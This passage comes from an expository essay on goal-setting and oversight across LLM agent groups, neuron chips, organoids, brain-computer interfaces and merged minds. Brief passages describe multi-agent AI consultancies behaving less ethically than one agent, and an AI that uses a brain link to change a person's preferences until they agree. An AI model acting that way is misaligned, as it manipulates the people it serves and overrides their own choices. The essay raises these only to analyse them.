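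In that harsher setting, the agents often drafted laws to expel members and then voted them down. To find out why, Rehm asked eight models to vote on versions of one expulsion law. Only 8.3% of votes were in favor when the preview named the agent that the law would expel immediately. Approval rose to 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they weren't simply confused.

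This suggests that the river's members should agree on sanctions before anyone breaks a rule, since a vote to punish the city by name may fail even if everyone accepts the principle. But agents may also pass harsh rules too easily when they don't know whom the rules will harm, so people should check what a law would do to each member before it takes effect. Fair procedure also seems to affect the models' approval of sanctions. Telling them that expulsion required evidence and a prior warning reduced approval for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the expelled agent would not survive reduced it by only 10. These results come from two laws and one game, so they may not carry over to other sanctions.

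Giving the group a stock of savings worked much better than adding laws alone. It raised the rate of survival without starvation in the harsh setting from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting the agents reason for longer had the same effect. When one agent could pass laws alone, the rate was 15%. A river fund for dry years might therefore improve compliance more than another penalty would, because a member facing ruin has little to lose by cheating.

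Rehm's agents made the laws, but the simulation carried them out. Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026) outlines an experiment that would switch on Ostrom's principles a few at a time to measure what each adds, but Rehm notes that the paper reports no completed evaluation.

### Agreeing on what happened

If the members don't want one party to run the enforcement program, each can run a copy and compare results. The copies must then agree on the same record of who took water and who paid a fine, even if one member lies or its computer fails. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree when up to f of them may be faulty in any way, including by telling different members different things. The river's three members therefore can't tolerate any faulty member, while four could tolerate one and seven could tolerate two.

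Suppose the city tells the farms that it took 2 units and tells the trust that it took 4. When the farms and the trust compare what they were told, they find a contradiction. But the farms can't tell who lied, because they would hear the same reports if the city had honestly said 2 to both and the trust was lying about it. With a fourth honest member, there would be three reports of the city's statement, and all the honest members could accept the majority version.

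A related problem arises if a member can fall silent. If a group of three must keep working when one member is missing, it has to accept decisions by any two. A dishonest city could then agree with the farms that it had paid a fine and with the trust that it hadn't. With four members, each decision needs three, and any two groups of three share at least two members. At least one of those is honest and won't support both versions.

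Digital signatures can lower the number of members a group needs to tolerate a faulty one. If the city signs both of its statements, the farms and the trust can compare them and prove that it lied. With signatures and a known limit on message delays, a group of three can tolerate one faulty member. If messages may take any length of time, the group still needs four.

The members could invite the fishing village to be the fourth member. It has a strong interest in an honest record, and it could help keep the record without getting a vote on the river plan. An extra copy of the farms' agent wouldn't work, since the farms could make both copies lie. Four members with the same software may not be enough either, because one bug or one attack could affect them all.

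Such a protocol only guarantees that the honest members share the same record. If the city tampers with its meter, everyone will agree on a false reading, so the members still need inspections. They also need a way to enforce their verdict. A shared program can hold each member's deposit and release it only when enough members agree, so they don't have to trust a single treasurer. But the program can't close a valve that the city controls, so a city that values the extra water more than its deposit and the others' future cooperation will keep pumping.

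## Setting goals for systems built partly from living tissue

Contracts, fines and written rules work only on members that can understand them. Neurons on a chip can't understand them, but they respond to electrical and chemical signals. A designer who wants the neurons to pursue a goal has to translate it into those signals.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, break this task into parts. In simplified form, their model is

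action = d(b(e(x)))

new b = g(b, r)

Here x is the state of the task, e turns it into electrical stimulation, b is the tissue's response, and d turns that response into an action. After the action, the designer delivers feedback r, and g is how the tissue changes as a result. The designer chooses e, d and r, but g depends on the biology of the cells. A designer who works with neurons therefore has less control than the developer of a language model, who also chooses the model's learning rule.

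### The DishBrain experiment

The best-known attempt is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues used to teach neurons a version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They placed about 800,000 mouse brain cells, or about a million human cells derived from stem cells, on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes.

Eight of the electrodes signaled the ball's position. The electrode that pulsed indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the neurons' firing in two other areas of the chip and moved the paddle up or down depending on which area fired more. The areas were the same for every culture, so the cells started with no link between the ball's position and the paddle's movement.

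After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they delivered four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage. The game then paused for four seconds and restarted with the ball moving in a random direction.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies over time? |
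|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons that received no signals about the game | 42 | No |
| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in software | 38 | No |

The improvement had a t statistic of 6.15 for mouse neurons and 10.44 for human neurons. If each session counts as one observation, these are sizeable gains of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. But the sessions weren't independent, because they came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures. The researchers also neither randomised the experiments nor ran them blind. The cultures played badly by ordinary standards, since a "long rally" meant more than three hits. Human cultures started worse than most of the controls but finished ahead of all of them.

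A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual signals, a burst after a hit and random pulses after a miss. A second group received silence in place of both. In a third group, which received no feedback, the ball bounced off the back wall after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual signals improved over time, but the silent group still did better than the no-feedback group, which had the same information about the ball. Information alone was therefore not enough, and the cultures also needed some consequence that depended on what they did.

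Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start learning from scratch each session.

### Why unpredictable feedback might work

Neurons have no obvious reason to care about Pong. Kagan and colleagues based their feedback on the free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of their co-authors. It holds that a system that maintains a boundary with its surroundings will tend to reduce a quantity called free energy:

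F = −ln p(s) + D

The first term is surprise, where p(s) is the probability that the system's internal model assigns to the input s. D, which is never negative, measures the error in the system's beliefs about what caused the input. A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting so that it receives input it expects.

If a pulse is equally likely to arrive at any of eight electrodes, its surprise is ln 8, or about 2.1. A burst that always arrives at all eight has a surprise near 0 once the model predicts it. A culture that acts to reduce surprise should come to hit the ball, because missing it brings random pulses.

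Some of the recordings fit this account. The cells' activity was less random during play than at rest, and became more random after a miss. But it became even more random after silence, from which the cultures learned less. Kagan and colleagues also discuss a simpler explanation, that the burst after a hit may stabilise the connections that produced it, while random pulses may disrupt the connections that led to a miss. The experiment makes these explanations hard to separate, because the signal after a miss was less predictable than the signal after a hit, but also stronger and 40 times as long.

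### The dispute over "sentience"

The paper's title says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal, *Neuron*, that the results didn't support claims of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that "sentience" has several meanings and that they had stated which one they were using.

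The critics have the better case about the word "sentience", which most readers take to mean the capacity to feel. The experiment didn't test for feeling, and a thermostat that learns a household's habits might meet the paper's definition. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, also cite a study in which an inanimate gel improved at Pong when researchers connected it to the game. Improvement at a game is therefore weak evidence even of ordinary neural learning unless the controls are good.

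### Newer results from chips and organoids

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, now sells a neuron chip called the CL1. Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, used CL1s to test how much the choice of signals matters. Neurons steered a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The stimulation indicated whether the smell of food was strongest in front, to the left, or to the right or behind. The agent could turn either way or move forward.

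The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and speed of the pulses, on 26 cultures for more than 4,000 hours. Only 12 combinations produced consistent learning. With the best settings, cultures scored 3.6 to 5.6 times as high as replayed recordings of spontaneous neural activity, and about 1.2 times as high as a standard reinforcement-learning program. The comparison with the program favours the neurons, because each had only 150 steps to learn, far fewer than such programs normally get. A few lines of code that turned towards the smell could do most of the task without learning.

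The failures are more relevant to alignment. With the worst settings, the match between the signal and the agent's action declined from one episode to the next. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as real adaptation that was not aligned with the task. They had picked the best and worst settings by score, so some of the contrast was expected. But the decline shows how tissue might keep changing in response to feedback without moving towards the designer's goal.

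Robbins and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gave mouse brain organoids (small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells) the task of balancing a pole on a virtual cart. The rate of stimulation indicated the pole's angle, and the firing of selected neurons pushed the cart left or right. When average performance over the last five attempts fell below the average over the last twenty, a reinforcement-learning program chose a pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had previously been followed by an improvement.

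According to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), the organoids reached the required standard in 46% of training cycles with this coaching and in 4.5% with random stimulation. An earlier preprint reported 22.8% and 4.4%, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. After 45 minutes of rest, performance returned to its starting level. The target remained in the software, which had to keep training the tissue to meet it.

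In reservoir computing, a different method, designers hardly try to give the tissue a goal. The neurons turn incoming signals into complicated patterns, and the designers train only the software that reads them. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit, in *Bilim insanları peşine düştü*, reports that a laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln used a CL1 in this way to play Mario Kart, cutting training from days to minutes. If the result holds up, the goals of some hybrid systems could be entirely in the machine part, where people can inspect and change them.

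### Flatworms with two heads

Some tissue already has targets of its own. A planarian flatworm can regrow its whole body from a fragment. Its cells hold different voltages across their membranes and pass electrical signals to each other through channels called gap junctions. The pattern of voltages helps determine which end of the fragment becomes the head.

In 2017, Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and colleagues cut fragments from the middle of flatworms and briefly exposed them to octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. About a quarter grew a head at each end, and the rest looked normal. When the researchers later cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new fragments grew two heads. The two-headed worms also kept producing two-headed worms when cut again. Nobody had altered their genes, and reversing the voltage change caused by the octanol restored normal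 regrowth.

Levin's preprint *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* describes such electrical networks as storing a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat, which the cells work to restore. If that is right, the researchers edited the target of a whole collective without reprogramming any cell. The cells could already build a head, and a brief signal changed where they built one. The edit may have lasted when the Pong training didn't because it redirected something the tissue was already regulating.

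A more modest explanation is that voltage flips a chemical switch. Blocking the protein beta-catenin can also produce two-headed worms, so the lasting record of the body plan might be chemical. Durant and colleagues found no difference in key head-and-tail genes between ordinary worms and altered worms that looked normal, which counts against the simplest version of this idea.

On either explanation, signals can redirect a collective, but only towards things it can already do. The researchers could make worms grow an extra head, but they couldn't produce any body they wanted. They also couldn't choose which fragments would change, and most of the altered worms looked normal. So a designer who edits a system this way would have to disturb it afterwards to find out whether its target had changed.

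### The task, the tissue's regulation and its interests

Suppose the wetland trust uses a neuron chip to control a sluice gate and keep at least 30 units of water in the river. The designer sends the chip a steady burst when a gauge reads 30 or more, and random pulses when it reads less.

The tissue also regulates itself, for example by adjusting its own level of firing. If the free-energy account is correct, it will settle on whatever makes its input predictable. It would not favor a healthy river over a gate position that traps water around the gauge and keeps the reading at 35 while the wetland dries out, because both would make its input predictable.

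DishBrain had a milder form of this problem. When one motor area was naturally more active than the other, the paddle shot to one side, so the software had to rescale the firing in both areas. Cultures with very uneven activity still did no better than the controls. Kagan and colleagues also checked that the successful cultures hadn't simply kept the paddle in a corner.

Tissue has an interest in something only if it can be good or bad for the tissue itself. How well the gate works doesn't show whether the random pulses hurt the cells. Keith Hengen, a biologist who was not involved in the organoid study, noted that the organoids had no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain and "no goals to pursue". So the tissue could learn a task without any sign that the task mattered to it.

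### Motivations that nobody put there

Levin argues that a built system's real mind appears in what it does despite its design, and that this behavior may have little to do with the task people force on it. His laboratory is now trying to measure how closely this behavior and the task are related.

His simplest evidence comes from sorting algorithms, which put numbers in order. In a 2024 paper with Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein, he had each number move itself using one of several standard methods. When numbers in the same array used different methods, those with the same method tended to cluster partway through the sorting. The code contained no instruction to cluster and no way for a number to detect which method a neighbour used.

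Levin's other examples are biobots, small moving structures made of living cells. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Levin and colleagues reported that clusters of frog cells pushed loose cells into piles, some of which developed into new moving clusters. Anthrobots, made from human windpipe cells, helped damaged nerve cells in a dish grow back across a gap. Levin says he is heartened that this first major new ability was a form of healing, but warns that later ones may be less benign.

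These behaviours could be read as side effects rather than signs of a motive. Different sorting methods move numbers at different speeds, so numbers with the same method may end up together for a while, as runners of similar speed do in a race. Moving frog cells will sweep up loose material, and the piles then develop as frog cells do. Levin would reply that evolution never selected these cells for copying themselves this way, but that shows only that the behaviour is new, not that it comes from a motive.

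A better test would be to obstruct the behaviour. If numbers took longer routes to stay with their own kind, or Anthrobots found other ways to repair a gap, goals would explain something that side effects don't. Without such results, side effects are the more convincing explanation. Designers have to look for unplanned behaviour either way, because a side effect can do as much damage as behaviour driven by a goal.

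### What designers can specify, and who is in control

A designer can specify what the tissue receives, how software reads its firing, and what counts as success, but can't write "protect the wetland" into the cells. Any limit that matters should therefore be in the machine part, where learning can't weaken it. For example, the trust could use a gate that physically can't take the river below 30 units, whatever the neurons do.

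Control is also more divided than in the original experiment, where one laboratory did everything. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) describes a rack of 20 CL1 units, each with about 200,000 human neurons, that has been running in Singapore since August. Cortical Labs supplied the machines, a data-centre company supplied the building and the money, and the National University of Singapore's medical school grows the cells. Cortical Labs also lets customers run code on neurons remotely. The table applies the three powers of control to a shared system like this.

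| Power | Who is likely to hold it | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goals of the whole | The customer, through the signals and feedback | The tissue may adapt to something else |
| Changing the parts | The manufacturer for the chip, and the laboratory for the cells | Nobody can restore a culture to an earlier state |
| Stopping the whole | The customer for a session, and the host for life support | The cells keep changing between sessions, and die without life support |

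The customer might also hand over the first power to a language model. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025) proposes having one design an organoid's virtual worlds and training programme. Linking chips together would make it even harder to tell what each part is adapting to. Edwards (2026) reports in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* that Cortical Labs has joined 15 units into a system called HIVE, in which groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem.

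### Welfare precautions

Nobody has shown that neurons on chips can suffer, and there is no agreed test for it. In 2019, the bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed that researchers use brain organoids that might be conscious only when simpler methods won't do, make them no more complex than necessary, and avoid needless harm. In 2023, Lena Smirnova and colleagues called for ethicists to work inside organoid research teams from the start, with public involvement.

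The feedback needs particular attention because it would be the most likely source of suffering if the tissue could suffer. DishBrain cultures didn't improve over time when silence replaced the random pulses, though silence might seem kinder. The organoid method uses feedback more sparingly, giving no training signal while performance is improving.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch suggests treating an organoid as a serious candidate for sentience if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. The tissue in these experiments came from the cortex or hippocampus, so it wouldn't qualify. But David Haussler, a leader of the organoid study, expects that lasting learning will probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions. He also warns that replacing robot controllers with lab-grown brain tissue would raise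 serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. In October 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* that Cortical Labs had used neurons on a chip to steer a robot dog towards a target.

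## Setting goals for people joined to machines and to each other

Unlike neurons on a chip, a person joined to a machine can say what they want. This should make it much easier to set the system's goals, if the machine reads the person's wishes correctly and doesn't change them. Neither is certain, whether the system connects one brain to a computer, one brain to another, or several brains and computers in a single task.

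### Software that completes an intention

A cap of electrodes can detect attempted movements without surgery, but the signals are weak. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that engineers at the school paired such a cap with an AI "copilot", which uses a camera pointed at a table to infer what the user is trying to do. Four people used the system to hit targets with a cursor and to move four blocks with a robotic arm. One participant, a man with paralysed legs, moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish without it. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that he also hit cursor targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate, compared with 2.1 times for the others.

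The copilot was less reliable on a timed test with one block. According to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), the same man succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without it. The researchers also tested two other people with paralysed legs, but the decoder couldn't read their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

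Speech implants rely on software even more. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease communicate with up to 97.5% accuracy using a 125,000-word vocabulary. The decoder estimates which sounds he is trying to make, and a language model picks the words that best fit those sounds. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. In both systems, the software favours likely sentences over unlikely ones, even when the person meant an unlikely one.

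### Shared control and the question of who chose

In shared control, a device combines the user's decoded signal with information from its own sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes this as a trade-off, because the more the sensors influence the device, the less the user does. Some systems switch control between the user and the device. In *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach*, the user steers a robot by thought until the software judges that the user needs help, and then the robot ignores the user's commands and drives itself.

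Other systems blend the two signals. Suppose a woman with a robotic arm wants water, which is on her right, and there is coffee on her left. The decoder turns her brain signal into a number h, from −10 for firmly left to +10 for firmly right. The software makes its own prediction, a, on the same scale, and the arm follows

u = (1 − α)h + αa

where α is the weight on the software's prediction. Her signal this morning is weak, at +2. She usually drinks coffee, so the software predicts −10. If α is 0.5, u is −4 and she gets coffee. She would have got water only if α had been below 1/6.

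Asking whether the woman could have changed the result is more useful than saying that she and the software chose together. If α is 0.4, her strongest signal gives +2 and the arm goes right, so she can overrule the software. If α is 0.5, her strongest signal only stops the arm. Above 0.5, she gets coffee whatever she wants, and the choice belongs to the software and the engineer who set α. Even at 0.4, her control depends on how strong a signal she can produce. Her signal may be weak because of a poor electrode, even if her desire is strong, so the software can most easily overrule the people who most need help.

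The mistake can also reinforce itself. If the software records the coffee as her choice, it will predict coffee more confidently tomorrow. The designer could prevent this by storing her signal separately from the prediction and learning only from choices she confirms.

The UCLA arm made a similar mistake. It picked up or placed a block automatically once it came within 2.54 cm of a suitable spot, and in some early trials it also had to calculate that that spot was the most likely target. In one of those trials, it passed over the right block and took a wrong one. The researchers knew it was the wrong block because they had told the participant which one to move, but nobody would have that record at home.

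Shared control can still leave people much freer than they were. In Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the study's researchers notes that paralysed people now depend on caregivers for the same tasks, and that caregivers also misread their wishes. But he wants more general AI models to infer more of what the user intends, which would make it more important to let the user overrule them. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues warn that highly automated systems can reduce people's sense of control. Their system offers three levels of help, from assisted steering to full automation.

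### Three people, one game

The best-known link between human brains is still a small experiment. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two Senders could see the falling block and the gap below it, but the Receiver, who decided whether to rotate the block, couldn't see the gap.

Each Sender answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. If the answer was "rotate", a magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head made the Receiver see a flash, and if it was "don't rotate", the Receiver saw no flash. The Receiver chose using the same kind of lights, then the Senders saw the result and could send a correction. Five groups averaged 13 correct answers in 16 trials, although each message carried only one bit, a yes or no.

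The software also made one Sender's message wrong in 10 of the 16 trials. Receivers learned to follow the other Sender, whose messages shared 0.336 bits of information with the Receivers' decisions, compared with 0.051 for the unreliable Sender's. So people can judge the reliability of a source that reaches them only through their brains, at least when there is a right answer and everyone wants it. Judging reliability wouldn't help the river's members choose between P and Q, because the city and the farms both accurately report what they want.

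In a network of brains and computers, the members may not know they share a task. A 2023 paper by David Lyreskog and colleagues, from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics & Humanities, discusses an experiment in which three monkeys moved a marker through three dimensions. Each controlled only two, so none could do it alone. They succeeded without being aware of each other. Each monkey wanted a treat, and the researchers had decided what the group would do to earn it.

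Networks of human brains have grown little since BrainNet. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses it as the main example and treats an "Internet of Brains" as a future idea. Newer work mostly connects people through machines. For example, Douglas and colleagues let several users direct several robots in a shared kitchen, using brain signals, muscle signals and eye movements. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes this as part of a shift towards machines that offer help before the user gives a command.

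### When the system changes what people want

Some implants act directly on a person's mood or motivation. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with severe depression whose implant detects brain activity linked to her symptoms and responds with a few seconds of stimulation. Her depression eased quickly and later went into remission. Devices that adjust themselves like this are called closed-loop. US regulators approved one from Medtronic in February 2025, though for the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease and not for mood.

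Stimulation can also have unintended effects. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported on a Dutch man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

A taste for country music is harmless, but the case shows why it is hard to set goals for such systems. The person supplies the values that the system should serve, but is also a part of the system that it can change. Suppose the river's three negotiators wear stimulators, and a computer must find the plan with the highest total satisfaction. Plan Q scores 18 and loses to P, which scores 19. If the computer makes the wetland trust's negotiator feel content whenever anyone mentions Q, her score for it might rise from 2 to 9. Q would then win with 25, though the wetland would be no better off.

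A ban on changing preferences would go too far. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin notes that puberty remodels the brain and changes a person's priorities, and few adults want their childhood priorities back. Treatment for depression is also meant to change what people feel like doing. A designer therefore needs a way to distinguish changes a person can accept as their own from changes the system has imposed.

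| Test | Question | Why the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Did the person agree to this kind of change beforehand? | Nobody can foresee every effect |
| Endorsement after reflection | Does the person still want the new preference after learning where it came from? | The device may have changed how they reflect |
| Reversibility | Can the person get the old preference back? | A brief change can be manipulative, and a permanent one can be welcome |
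| Comparison off the device | Does the person hold the preference when the device is off? | Illness or withdrawal can distort preferences too |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a basis for the second test in 1971, when he argued that a desire is truly someone's own if they want it to move them to act. But a device that made the negotiator love Plan Q could also make her glad that she loved it. John Christman's later test is whether she would have resisted the change if she had watched it happening. A desire created by the device is less likely to pass this test, because she probably would have objected to a computer rewarding her for agreeing. However, she has to judge this with the brain that the device has changed.

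The off-device test avoids this problem and can work well with prior consent. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Parkinson's patient whose stimulator let him move but made him manic. With it off, he was calm but severely disabled. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, when he was competent, and he chose to keep the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. His wish to continue would have carried little weight if he had expressed it only while manic, but he had made the same choice while calm and aware of the consequences.

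Depression is a harder case, because with the device off a patient may want nothing at all. Treating that as her authentic preference would mistake a symptom for her own wishes. Her values before she became ill may be a better guide, if she or her family can describe them.

Prior consent also weakens as the change deepens. *When Two Become One*, which considers two people joining their minds, warns that a patient's interests before and after merging can conflict, and that instructions written in advance may not settle the conflict. The person who signed them couldn't have known what the merged person would care about.

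None of the tests is enough alone, but the river's designers could combine them. The computer would use the scores that the negotiators gave before the link was switched on. A negotiator could revise her scores only with the stimulator off and after seeing a record of what it had done, and she would have to make the same revision again a week later. These rules would sometimes delay a sincere change of mind, but they would also remove the computer's incentive to create a false one, unless the effects of stimulation lasted more than a week.

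### Arguments for merging minds

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider joining brains so closely that they become one mind. They start from surgery that cuts the fibres between the brain's two halves, which seems to leave the patient with two separate streams of consciousness. Connecting two people's brains might merge two streams into one. An economist joined to a physicist could then notice a link between their fields that neither would have thought to ask about.

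Merging could also end free-riding. If the city and the farms became one mind with one set of desires, neither could gain by leaving the work to the other, and they would need no fines or contracts. But Sotala and Valpola mostly consider people who already share a goal. If the goals differ, something has to determine which survive. In their account of attention, rival signals compete and the one with the most support from neighbouring areas wins. If goals worked the same way, those of the brain with more or stronger connections could win under an aggregation rule that nobody had chosen.

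The technology to merge two people's minds is a long way off. About 200 to 250 million fibres connect the two halves of a brain, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that merging two people would take at least millions of connections. A chip that Columbia University announced in December 2025 has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time.

Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, ask whether people should want to join a hivemind. They separate rational unity, in which a group shares beliefs, desires and plans, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. Couples and companies already have some rational unity, so a hivemind would be a matter of degree. They argue that closer union could bring greater intimacy, solve problems too large for individuals, and give people a meaningful part in something that outlives them. They also argue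 that it could make people more impartial, since without separate selves nobody could favour themselves over others.

Problem-solving is the strongest argument for unity, because a cure for cancer is valuable whoever finds it. But it supports only as much unity as the problem requires, and ordinary research teams manage with very little. Impartiality is a weaker argument, because if a city and a farm cooperative merged, they would stop favouring themselves over each other but could still ruin the fishing village downstream.

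Danaher and Petersen reject forced merging. They think people in partial unions should be free to withdraw, and they compare complete union to assisted dying, which a person might rationally choose for the sake of something better. They advise trying moderate forms first. They also suggest that people could reach a hivemind gradually, with their existing values justifying each step. But each step may change the values by which people judge the next one, so someone could approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start.

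### Privacy, responsibility and exit

Privacy is already a practical problem. In the Stanford study of imagined speech, the decoder could pick up numbers when participants silently counted shapes, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers. The researchers tested a safeguard in which decoding starts only after the user imagines a password, and the system recognised the password more than 98% of the time. In the river case, a link that exposed everyone's true scores would end misreporting. If it exposed only the trust's scores, the city could learn the worst deal the trust would accept while keeping its own limit secret.

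Responsibility is harder to assign because the usual theories of joint action require people to intend to act together. Lyreskog and colleagues imagine an algorithm that combines the brain signals of thousands of people into one decision. Perhaps none of them would recognise the decision as their own. They tentatively propose that members are responsible for what they intended or could foresee, and that if nobody can separate the members again, others may have to treat the whole as one individual. The first rule seems fair to the members, but in a network too complex for anyone to understand, it could excuse all of them. Whoever designed or ran the algorithm should then answer for the result, since they chose a way of making decisions whose results nobody could foresee.

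Some people want to stay joined to a machine, and a right to leave doesn't protect them. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures. When the company behind it ran out of money, she had to have it removed, although she had tried to buy it. She told researchers that it had become part of her. A test that treats reversible changes as safe would miss this kind of harm.

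### Merging as an answer to alignment

Some technology leaders have proposed merging with AI to make it safe. In a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that joining them into one team is probably the best outcome. In 2019, Elon Musk presented a brain implant from his company Neuralink and described its long-term aim as a kind of symbiosis with AI. A more modest argument is that AI could learn people's values more accurately from their brains than from their words.

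Reading a person's values more accurately would help an AI interpret vague instructions, but an AI can know what a person wants without acting on it. If the link to the brain can also stimulate it, a badly aligned AI would have a direct way to change the person until they agreed with it. A read-only link would be safer, though an AI can still persuade people through a screen.

Closer union doesn't settle whose aims prevail either. Like the robotic arm, the merged system might have goals of the form (1 − α) × the person's + α × the AI's, and we can't tell what α is just from knowing that the two have merged. α could also rise over time. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, however much information their senses take in. If that is right, a faster connection would let the AI do more without letting the person decide much more,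 and waiting for the person would slow the system down more and more.

Even a perfect merger of a person and an AI, in which the person's values always took priority, would align the AI only with that person. The three river negotiators, each joined to an AI, would still want different plans. If all three pairs merged into one mind, that mind would still have to weigh the same conflicting scores, and people outside it would find it much harder to see how it did so.

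## Finding out what the whole system is pursuing

A group's aims may not appear in its members' instructions. In the withdrawal game, each agent's only instruction is to earn as much as it can for its owner, yet the three reliably take a total of 9 units. Harmless instructions can also be a poor guide to how a group will behave, since the AI consultancies described earlier behaved less ethically than a single agent given the same request.

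Outcomes are also a poor guide on their own. If the wetland dries out, the agents may have been pursuing something that conflicts with it, trying to protect it but relying on a faulty gauge, or acting with no common aim at all. Großmann argues that harm can't establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe damage, judging that system only by results would make it misaligned in hindsight. The river's members should therefore write down what they want before they see what happens. They will still need tests to find out what the group is doing instead, if anything.

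### Disturbing the system

A system that pursues a goal should resist when something pushes it away from that goal. Suppose a pump at the farms sticks open and takes 3 extra units of water a day. If the city and the trust soon take 3 fewer units a day between them, the group may be holding the river at a certain level.

Recovery alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a ball in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. Finding a way around an obstacle is stronger evidence. The psychologist William James made this point in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, whereas Romeo climbs the wall to reach Juliet. On the river, a tester could block the agents' usual response, for example by locking the city's pump at its current rate, and see whether the other agents restore the level another way.

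The result also depends on how far the tester pushes the group. In experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B settled on "gender self-identification" if they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started on the other side, some groups still settled on it and others moved to near-unanimity against it. When 45 started on the other side, almost no groups settled on it. A tester who tried only small pushes would have concluded that the group had one fixed preference. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B returned to the same position from every starting point, so whether a large push changes the outcome also depends on the model.

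### Changing what the actions achieve

A more demanding test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that pass this test. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so its fit is no evidence of an aim.

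Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should switch sides if it learns that the cheese is now usually on the left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slips the wrong way.

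These responses don't yet show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on the right-hand square when cheese tends to be there. To find out, experimenters can break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse only wants cheese, it will stop adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that changes each part of a system in turn and identifies which parts are decisions and which are goals. They prove that it gives the right answer under some assumptions, including that the agents learn of every change and always respond in the best way.

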